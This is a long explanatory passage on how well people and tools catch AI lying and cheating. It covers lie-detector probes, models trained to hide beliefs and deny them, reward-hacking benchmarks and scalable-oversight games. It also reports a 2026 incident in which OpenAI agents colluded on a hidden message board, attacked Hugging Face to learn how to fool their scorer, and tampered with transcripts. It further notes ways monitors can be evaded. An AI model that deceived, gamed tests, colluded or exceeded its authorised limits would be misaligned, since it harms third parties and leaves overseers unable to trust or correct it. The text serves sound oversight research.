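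Unlike the perfect bettor, GPT-4.1 left useful evidence of its lying in how it replied. The players mostly examined what the agents claimed, and nobody had told them to look at how the agents replied. Candussio and colleagues leave open whether people would do better with that instruction. The statistical model also had a big advantage over the players, because the researchers trained it on games in which they had already labelled the liar.

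The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4.1 lies better than people. No human liars played the same game, and 56.6% is about what people manage against one another. The stories were also fictional, so the players had no outside records to check. The players were festival visitors taking part for fun.

Tells like these are also easy to remove. Someone who wanted a model to lie better could instruct it not to answer questions with questions. Training the model to win the game against a detector that counts question marks would probably have the same effect, much as training on users' ratings removes clumsy flattery. A tell can help catch a given model's lies, but it is unlikely to last.

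### Looking at the cards

Researchers' best hope of detecting lies better is to examine a model's internal activity. If a model represents one thing as true while stating another, that activity might reliably reveal the lie. *Did you lie?*, a study from AISI by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), is one of the broadest tests of this approach so far. It uses a common definition, under which a model lies if it makes a false statement while believing it to be false.

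In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies while raising a false alarm on only 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found an error in how the published code set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies. An alarm is still strong evidence of a lie, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence of honesty than it first seemed. If half of a model's answers were lies, lies would make up about 4% of the answers that raised no alarm at the original rate, and about 21% at the corrected rate.

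Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors:

- A chain-of-thought judge is a second language model that reads the first one's written reasoning.
- A logprob classifier uses the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" when it answers follow-up questions.
- The Apollo probe, an existing design, reads the model's internal activity.
- The new Did-You-Lie probe also reads internal activity, but on conversations that include a follow-up question about whether the model has just lied.

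They first tried the detectors on 31 openly available models prompted to lie about trivia. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when not prompted to lie, which is evidence that it knew the truth. The prompts gave the models various reasons to lie, such as pressure or a role to play, and half also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged.

All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a model's general capability and how detectable its lies were ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector. That counts against the idea that a larger capability gap always makes a vice harder to catch. Cooney and colleagues had removed the questions that each model got wrong, so the trend can't be explained by weaker models being unable to lie about answers they often don't know.

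Probes may also have seemed to get worse as models grew because of how researchers trained them. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found this pattern in Google's Gemma 3 models with the standard training method, which used too narrow a range of text. Probes trained on more varied styles of writing detected deception almost perfectly in both the 4-billion and the 27-billion-parameter models, even in styles that were new to the probe. Their average AUROC was about 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing.

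### Lies that come from training

Prompted lies are convenient for experiments, but they aren't what worries people most. A model that someone has just told to lie has the instruction in front of it, whereas a model that learned to hide something during training has no such instruction. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to have a secret and deny it. (Researchers call models like these "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.)

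One of them acts on the belief that the user is a woman. If a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. If the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, it writes in its private reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing, then answers that it has no information about their gender. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English, but not in other languages.

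The table gives the detectors' balanced accuracy on these models. This is the average of the share of lies the detectors caught and the share of honest answers they cleared. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|
| The two earlier designs (logprob classifier and Apollo probe) | 0.50 and 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.65 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.82 |

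The three detectors that don't read the reasoning had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies by the corresponding ordinary models. Two of them became useless, and the third still worked, but less well. The probe that Wen and colleagues tried on misleading arguments had failed similarly.

These models were the same size as the ones that had lied on instruction, so size doesn't explain the drop, but their lying came from training. A probe has to learn what a lie looks like from examples, unlike a person looking through a hole in the ceiling, who already knows what an ace looks like. Training may have produced lies that look different inside the model.

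These models were also a fairly easy test, because Cooney and colleagues didn't train them to evade the detectors. They call that an important next step. In *Preference learning with lie detectors can induce honesty or evasion*, which Candussio and colleagues cite, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave study what happens when developers use a lie detector in training. If a developer rewards a model whenever the detector doesn't flag a lie, the model can earn the reward by telling the truth or by lying in a way the detector misses, and the detector can't distinguish the two.

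### Why the detectors are hard to test

A detector can also score well without detecting lies. *Rift* (2026), a study of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained a probe on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on another, such as science. Every prompt for a lie began by inviting the model to play a game of fiction, while every honest prompt was a short, direct question. A probe that recognised the game would therefore score as well as one that recognised lying. *Rift* points this out and suggests training on one format of deception and testing on another.

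Some training methods avoid that shortcut. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a detector by Cundy and Gleave that learns from pairs of truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt, so it can't rely on differences between prompts to spot the lie. The paper also gives eight earlier probes a harder test, using personas that contradict the facts. Its full title refers to "role-play failures" and "spurious correlations". The latter are accidental differences between lies and truths that a probe can detect instead of the lie.

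Role play makes lies harder to detect because a speaker can knowingly say something false without lying, as an actor does when he says "I am the Prince of Denmark." A model playing someone who believes the Earth is flat may be acting in this way, or it may temporarily represent the claim as true. A detector that flags every false statement will raise many false alarms on fiction, but one that ignores everything resembling fiction will miss a liar who treats the lie as a performance.

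Training a model to say something false doesn't guarantee a lie either. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green, which lies only if it still believes the sky is some other colour. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the words by habit without representing them as true or false. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If so, lie detectors may have failed some earlier tests because the model wasn't lying, and passed others by detecting something other than lies.

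For their own models, they required the hidden belief to appear in the written reasoning and to affect new tasks, such as the French translation. This standard is reasonable but circular, because researchers can't show that a model is lying without showing what it really believes, which already requires a way of detecting the lie. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method has caught. Since the best-hidden lies never get into the test, even a perfect score would be little evidence that a detector can catch them.

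How much this matters depends on what people want from a detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector can give a useful hint as one auditing tool among several, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. The strong hope is that it can support a confident claim, such as that there is at least a 95% chance that a model doesn't believe it has a certain harmful goal. They think the weak hope is still plausible but the strong one is well beyond current methods.

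The arithmetic supports them. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the model denies it. If a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 finds no lie and makes both kinds of error equally often, she should be 65% confident in the denial. With a balanced accuracy of 0.82, she should be 82% confident. To reach 95%, she needs a likelihood ratio of 19, but the better detector provides about 4.6. Two such results would be enough if they were independent, but two readings of the same model's reasoning are hardly independent.

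### Reading the reasoning

The chain-of-thought judge did best by a wide margin, partly because of how the test was designed. Cooney and colleagues had checked what their models believed by reading the models' written reasoning, so they selected lies that a reader of the reasoning could catch. They would have excluded a model whose reasoning never mentioned its secret.

Written reasoning is still valuable when it contains the lie in plain words, such as a note that the model should deny what it knows, because people can understand it without a classifier. But the model also writes the reasoning, and nothing forces the reasoning to be complete. If developers penalised incriminating notes in training, a model might stop writing them and go on lying. OpenAI has also reported that written reasoning is a less dependable way to understand GPT-6 Astra than it used to be.

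Even so, developers can still catch some deception in their newest systems. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had reportedly found more deception, and the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

A developer has advantages over someone chatting with the finished product. It can write the model's instructions, record every action the model takes and compare the two. It can also run the same situation hundreds of times and compare the results with an earlier model's. These outcome and aggregate checks don't require anybody to sense a lie from the wording of an answer.

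If tests haven't become more sensitive, an increase in detected deception probably means that models are deceiving more often. A decrease is harder to interpret, because models may be deceiving less often or hiding it better. Suppose one model deceives its testers in 10% of runs and they catch 80% of those cases, so they record deception in 8% of runs. Its successor deceives them in 20% of runs but is more skilful, so they catch only 30% of cases and record deception in 6% of runs. A company that compared only the recorded rates could wrongly conclude that the second model was more honest and release it.

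## Cheating on tests: reward hacking and the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

Cheating ought to be easier to catch than lying, which may involve only words. A cheat has to do something, such as copy an answer or change a mark, and most actions on a computer leave a record. But someone still has to find the cheating in that record, and an AI system that knows about the record may try to falsify it.

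### How far the comparison with students goes

A model that reward-hacks is like a student who gets a good mark by gaming the exam instead of learning the subject. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that offered them shortcuts. They could skip verifying their work, infer an answer from information near the task, or tamper with the functions that evaluated them. Students cheat in similar ways when they make up the check at the end of a calculation, glance at a neighbour's desk or alter the teacher's mark book.

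Models also seem to know the rules. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, describes models that cheated on their tasks but disavowed cheating when asked about it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that models gave an explicit rationale in their written reasoning in 72% of cheating episodes. Thaman takes this to suggest that models often present their cheating as legitimate problem-solving. Both findings can be true, since a model may condemn cheating in general and still describe its own cheating as a solution.

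The comparison with a student doesn't hold during training, because cheating gets the student a better mark but otherwise leaves them much the same. Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the model, so a cheat that scores well makes the model more likely to cheat again.

It may change other things too. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to do things nobody had trained it to do. It faked compliance with safety rules, and when researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misconduct.

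The other misconduct fell sharply when the training prompts said that cheating was allowed, and got worse when they strictly warned against it. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to associate cheating with breaking rules in general.

### Twelve hundred cheats

A company can also run the same model thousands of times at once. In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent broke in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, examines what the agents did next.

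OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the weakness the agent was supposed to use could not be exploited. Many of the agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to communicate with one another. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

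Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, and over 90% of these quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

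A human cheating ring of this size would be hard to hold together, because any recruit could report the others and students mostly want to pass their own exams. The agents had a familiar aim, but some gave up their own chances to help the rest, which few exam cheats would do for strangers. "Recruiters" looked for agents that had little budget left and talked them into experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but produce useful information for everyone else. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues attribute the cooperation partly to a general inclination to help "peers".

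### Nine days to find the culprit

The table's dates for the attack come from the blogger Philipp Dubach, who drew on Hugging Face's report. The dates of the two public announcements come from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 July | The agents enter Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
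| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent, without knowing whose |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

Hugging Face caught the attack and stopped it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. From these it could tell what the intruder had done, but not which model it was or who was running it. OpenAI had the records needed to find out, and it took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents.

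Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July.

A spot check could easily have missed the message board as well. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the board. Someone who read the records of ten agents chosen at random would probably not have found one that did.

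### What the agents were after

At first, the attack looked like cheating on a test. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. The Decoder also described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, in an article about METR's call for deeper investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. The agents hardly needed to steal answers, since they had found a general method for producing the flags within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. But the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would also read a transcript of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to learn how to get past this check from records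 of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face.

The agents were like students who already have the answers to a maths exam but break into the examiner's office to find out how much working they need to fake. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags, without attacking anybody.

Hugging Face's records could not have shown the agents' motive. A break-in of this kind is about equally likely whether an agent is looking for answers or studying the scorer, because either would lead it to search for material about the benchmark. The investigators could tell the motives apart because OpenAI gave them the messages from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The most common reason the agents gave for joining was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Others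 wanted solutions to particular tasks, so the early accounts were partly right.

The agents tried to hide their cheating. At least 20% of those in the investigators' dataset expressed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts. Some tried to edit the record of what they had already done, though the investigators did not see them alter the transcripts themselves this way. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made the record show a different command from the one it ran, but these were small tests and easy to spot. That figure counts only the tampering that somebody found. The evidence of motive survived largely because the agents seemed to have no interest in falsifying their reasoning. When they discussed tampering with transcripts, their stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. The investigators would have had a much harder job if the agents had wanted to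 fool them.

The agents had falsified little of the record, but it was very hard to use. At one minute per message, a person would need about 29 forty-hour weeks to read the board, not counting the transcripts. The investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. The agents on the board had also developed their own jargon. For most of the investigation, Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE" meant a project phase. They learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

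Anyone shown one plain message about fooling the scorer would have recognised it immediately as cheating. But no one could have read enough of the material to see who had organised the cheating or what it was for. The persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also produced too much for people to check directly, even though they had only one listener at a time.

The investigation had other limits. It covered only 7 to 13 July in any depth, and OpenAI could redact information before publication. The investigators say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI had not released. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

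### What cheating does to a measurement

METR had trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol before the attack. On 26 June, METR (2026) published an attempt to measure the model's "50% time horizon". This is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doesn't describe how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

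METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
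| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks of a certain length. It solves three honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on five. If testers count the cheating as failure, the model succeeded 30% of the time, and tasks of this length are beyond its horizon. If they exclude those attempts, it succeeded in three out of five, or 60%, and the tasks are within its horizon. If they count the cheating as success, the figure is 80%.

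None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may make the model look less able than it is, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out may skew the results, because the model may cheat more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. Excluding these attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

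METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models.

The two lower estimates also depend on detecting the cheating, because both count an undetected cheat as an honest success. A model that became better at hiding its cheating would therefore appear to have become both more capable and more honest.

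METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It argued that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch this, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. That inference looks weaker after July, when the same model took part in an attack that OpenAI needed nine days to trace. Catching crude misconduct is also limited evidence that a monitor would catch skilful misconduct. METR itself wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. That worry already has some basis, because in one type of incident OpenAI reported, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another instance of itself to hide evidence of misconduct.

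### Very low rates in late 2026

A few months later, some models did start to cheat much less. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security and safety, runs agents through 25 scenarios and publishes the share of runs in which they cheated. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan counts a run as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, crosses a forbidden boundary, or reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

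The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Part of this range must reflect real differences in behaviour. Gray Swan would have to be missing almost 99% of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating for Astra to cheat as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is hard to believe because Gray Swan's own researchers wrote the scenarios. But it would have to miss only about 80% for Astra to cheat as often as the two Claude models, so the order at the top of the table is much less certain.

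The average may also hide a problem in one kind of task. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%.

Claude Opus 5.5 did worse on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. It cheated 11% of the time, compared with 4.1% in Gray Swan's test, though it was still the most honest model on CheatBench. The next best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time, and Grok cheated 78% of the time. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so both figures for Claude could be right. A cheating rate depends on the situations tested, and 25 scenarios can't cover everything an inventive agent might try, including things few test designers would think of, such as a secret message board with 1,200 members.

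### Less cheating or better hiding?

A low cheating rate, like a fall in recorded deception, may reflect better behaviour or better hiding. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. This is a practical worry because METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment.

GPT-6.2 Astra got its 0.8% less than two months after reports that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have fixed the underlying problem in that time, or it may have trained the model until the company's own tests no longer detected it.

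*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tried three ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks: extra tests that the model couldn't see, a second language model acting as judge, and a check for changes to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added little. This is encouraging, but the researchers checked the methods against human review, so cheating that fooled both the judge and the human reviewers would not have counted as a miss.

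If the methods work independently, the overlap between them gives an estimate of how many cheating runs they all missed. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one method flags 20 runs, another flags 15, and 12 runs are on both lists. The first method found 12 of the second's 15, or 80%, so its 20 are probably about 80% of the total. That makes about 25 cheating runs, of which 23 are on at least one list and two are on neither. But a cheat hidden well enough to get past one method will often get past the other, in which case the true number is higher.

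Testers could also deliberately mix impossible tasks in with ordinary ones, which ExploitGym did by accident. A model that passes an impossible task must have cheated, even if its transcript shows no sign of it. To avoid being caught, the model would have to stop cheating on these tasks or work out which ones they are.

This method requires testers to know which tasks are impossible, and that gets harder as the capability gap grows. ExploitGym's developers didn't realise that some of their tasks had no solution. With a very capable model, testers could make the opposite mistake and accuse it of cheating when it had found an honest solution they had overlooked.

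Testers can also run the same task with and without signs that somebody is monitoring it. If the model cheats more often without those signs, that would be good evidence that it hides its cheating. Equal rates of cheating would be weaker evidence of honesty, because the model may suspect that somebody is watching both times.

Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to evade the monitors watching them. A monitor that wasn't used in training therefore provides better evidence than one that was, as with lie detectors. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a developer may still have trained on similar ones. METR thinks an ordinary test before release cannot show whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

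## Weaker overseers and stronger systems: how oversight fares as the gap grows

Few of the experiments so far varied the capability gap, so they offer little evidence about how quickly oversight weakens as a system becomes more capable than its overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this directly by having 14 language models play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. "Scalable oversight" is the field's term for supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisor.

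### Elo ratings and the size of a gap

Engels and colleagues measure the gap in Elo points, a rating system that comes from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters, and it predicts how often the weaker player will win:

> chance that the weaker side wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The weaker side's chance of winning is 50% with no gap, 24% with a gap of 200 points, and 9% with a gap of 400. Every further 400 points divides its odds by ten, so at 800 points it wins about one game in a hundred.

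The formula applies to ratings of skill at a particular game, not general ability, so an overseer won't necessarily fail 91% of the time when a system is 400 points more able in general. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. They then gave each model two more ratings for every game, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight, based on how often it won in each role.

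They expect a graph of game rating against general rating to be flat, then rise, then flatten again. It is flat at first because a player needs some minimum ability to play at all. For example, a toddler who is slightly cleverer than another will still lose every game of chess. The graph flattens again because many games have a best way to play, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

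A counting game showed all three phases. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Once a model has found that strategy, becoming more capable doesn't improve its play.

The slope of the middle part determines how much a lead in general ability helps. Suppose two models, an overseer and the system it oversees, are evenly matched at a game, and each extra point of general ability adds half a point of skill at evasion. If the system gains 400 points of general ability, it gains 200 points in the game, and the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. The 400 points would make no difference if the slope were zero or the system had already reached the upper plateau.

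### Lying in Mafia and arguing for a false answer

In Engels and colleagues' version of Mafia, a party game about lying, five villagers play against one Mafia player whose identity they don't know. Each night the Mafia player eliminates someone, and each day the survivors talk and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia player, and the Mafia player wins by surviving until only one villager is left.

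In one game, a villager called Emma reasoned that if she were the Mafia player, she would try to look cooperative and self-deprecating, which she was already doing. She asked Mary, the actual Mafia player, what Mary would do differently. Mary replied that any answer, even a reasonable one, might make her look more suspicious. Like the second man's advice about the business plan, Emma's behaviour could have come from either an honest person or a liar.

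More capable models were better both as liars and as villagers, but their skill as villagers rose faster. Detection therefore improves faster than deception when both sides improve together, but a liar that improves alone still gains an advantage.

In the debate game, two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a weaker model judges the transcript, winning if it picks the correct answer. More able judges won more often, but more able debaters were no better at beating them. This is to be expected when both debaters improve together, because the one defending the truth gets better at exposing errors as the other gets better at making them persuasive. The evidence is fairly thin, with only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one dataset more able judges did hardly any better than less able ones.

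For a system 400 general points above the overseer, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight succeeds 13.5% of the time in Mafia and 51.7% in debate. (Two other games, about sabotaged code and a simulated escape, gave 10.0% and 9.4%.)

### What the 400-point figures assume

The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a difference of 274 points, so no pair played across a 400-point gap. The estimates for that gap come from extending straight lines fitted to those models and assuming that no model reaches the upper plateau.

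They also assume a chain of overseers, called "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one. Each step covers a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game against a system of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of game skill for either side. Against a system 400 points more able, the overseer has a 50% chance of winning. With two steps of 200 points, the chance is 76% at each step and 58% of passing both. With four steps of 100 points, it is 85% at each step but only 52% of passing all four, so splitting the gap further no longer helps.

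The published figures use whichever number of steps gives the overseer the best chance of success. In a single game across the whole gap, the overseer would succeed at most 13.5% of the time in Mafia and 51.7% in debate.

A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, so 51.7% is little better than chance. Engels and colleagues note that guessing does well in debate but that random players almost never win the other games. The second claim looks wrong for Mafia. If the first night leaves four villagers and the Mafia player, a random vote has a one in five chance of removing the Mafia player. If it fails, the next night leaves two villagers and the Mafia player, and a second random vote has a one in three chance. Villagers who vote at random would therefore win about 47% of the time.

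On these estimates, villagers who listened to a far more able liar would do much worse than villagers who ignored the discussion and voted at random. This can happen because a skilled liar can direct suspicion at innocent players, and nobody equally skilled is there to object. In debate, an equally able opponent contests every false argument, so a judge who can't follow the dispute guesses instead of being led to the wrong answer.

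The liar and the false debater both practise familiar vices, and the nominal capability gap is the same, but the judge in the debate has an ally as capable as the liar. In these figures, the ally mostly protects the judge from being misled and does much less to help the judge find the truth.

### Does an opponent help a weaker judge?

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer before a judge and no opponent challenges that argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is usually in the same position as the judge in consultancy.

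Early results were promising but depended on the set-up. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) concluded that an adversary who points out lies should help supervisors who can't find the truth alone. The debaters in that experiment could read a text hidden from the judge, so some of the benefit may have come from quoting it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that stronger debaters made AI judges more accurate, though by less than earlier studies had suggested.

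Many of these comparisons also handicap consultancy by making the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) avoided this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* by having a strong model propose its own answer to a programming or logic problem. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the answer was right.

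Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. The judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected few additional correct answers. One of these judges, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, while the model it was judging, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%. Oversight can still be useful across a large gap when some of the extra ability is used to help the judge.

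In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest testing, before relying on a critic, whether it classifies answers more accurately than the judge and whether the judge will verify what it says. They found that a single critique provided most of the benefit and further rebuttals added no measurable benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, though, and the wrong answers were mostly mistakes, since nobody had told the proposer to defend something false.

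In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned false positions to debaters and included people among the judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technical topics outside the judges' expertise. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. Each judge chose between two statements before reading the debate and again afterward.

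The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in a separate group after consultancy. The improvement looks larger than it is because the debate group started below chance. With about 100 people in each experiment, the nine-point difference between the groups afterwards could also be luck. Even after the debate, the judges were only slightly more accurate than people judging lies unaided, who are right about 54% of the time.

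However, judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. Carro and colleagues pooled this experiment with one in which people read the debate and then discussed it in groups. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence after reading were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident.

AI judges did less well. When given no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop might be chance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading two strong debaters, which is no better than guessing.

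That collapse is consistent with Engels and colleagues' estimate. Two equally able advocates can make a weak judge abandon a correct answer it would have given alone, so adding an opponent isn't always safer than asking the judge directly.

### Debaters who learn to win

An opposing debater protects the judge only if good arguments do better than bad ones. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) with 369 people who read AI debates about detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In some versions, one side repeated its framing early, used logical fallacies, added jargon or said more.

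These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The researchers could not establish an effect for any single trick, but all four estimates favoured the side using the trick. The researchers had kept only tricks that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average overstates the effect of a trick chosen at random. A system trained to win debates would select its tricks in much the same way.

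The shift was about as large as the advantage over chance that Carro and colleagues found. If the same shift applied to their human judges, a liar who used such tricks against an opponent who didn't would lower the judges' accuracy from 57.6% to about 49%. If both sides used them, the effects might cancel, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that. Developers could let the honest side use them too, but that would mean training it to persuade people by unsound methods.

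In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as the source of reward in training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve maths problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to fool it. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a stronger form of the pattern Wen and colleagues found with human evaluators. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward increased with how often the judge rejected the solution, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

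| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Checking against the correct answer | 77.3% |

With the critic, peak accuracy improved only slightly, but accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters because a developer who lacks the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues also deliberately widened the gap by using a still weaker judge. This judge was easier to fool, but adding another round, in which the solver answered the critic, made up for it. This is direct evidence that a better procedure can offset a larger gap, at least over the range they tested.

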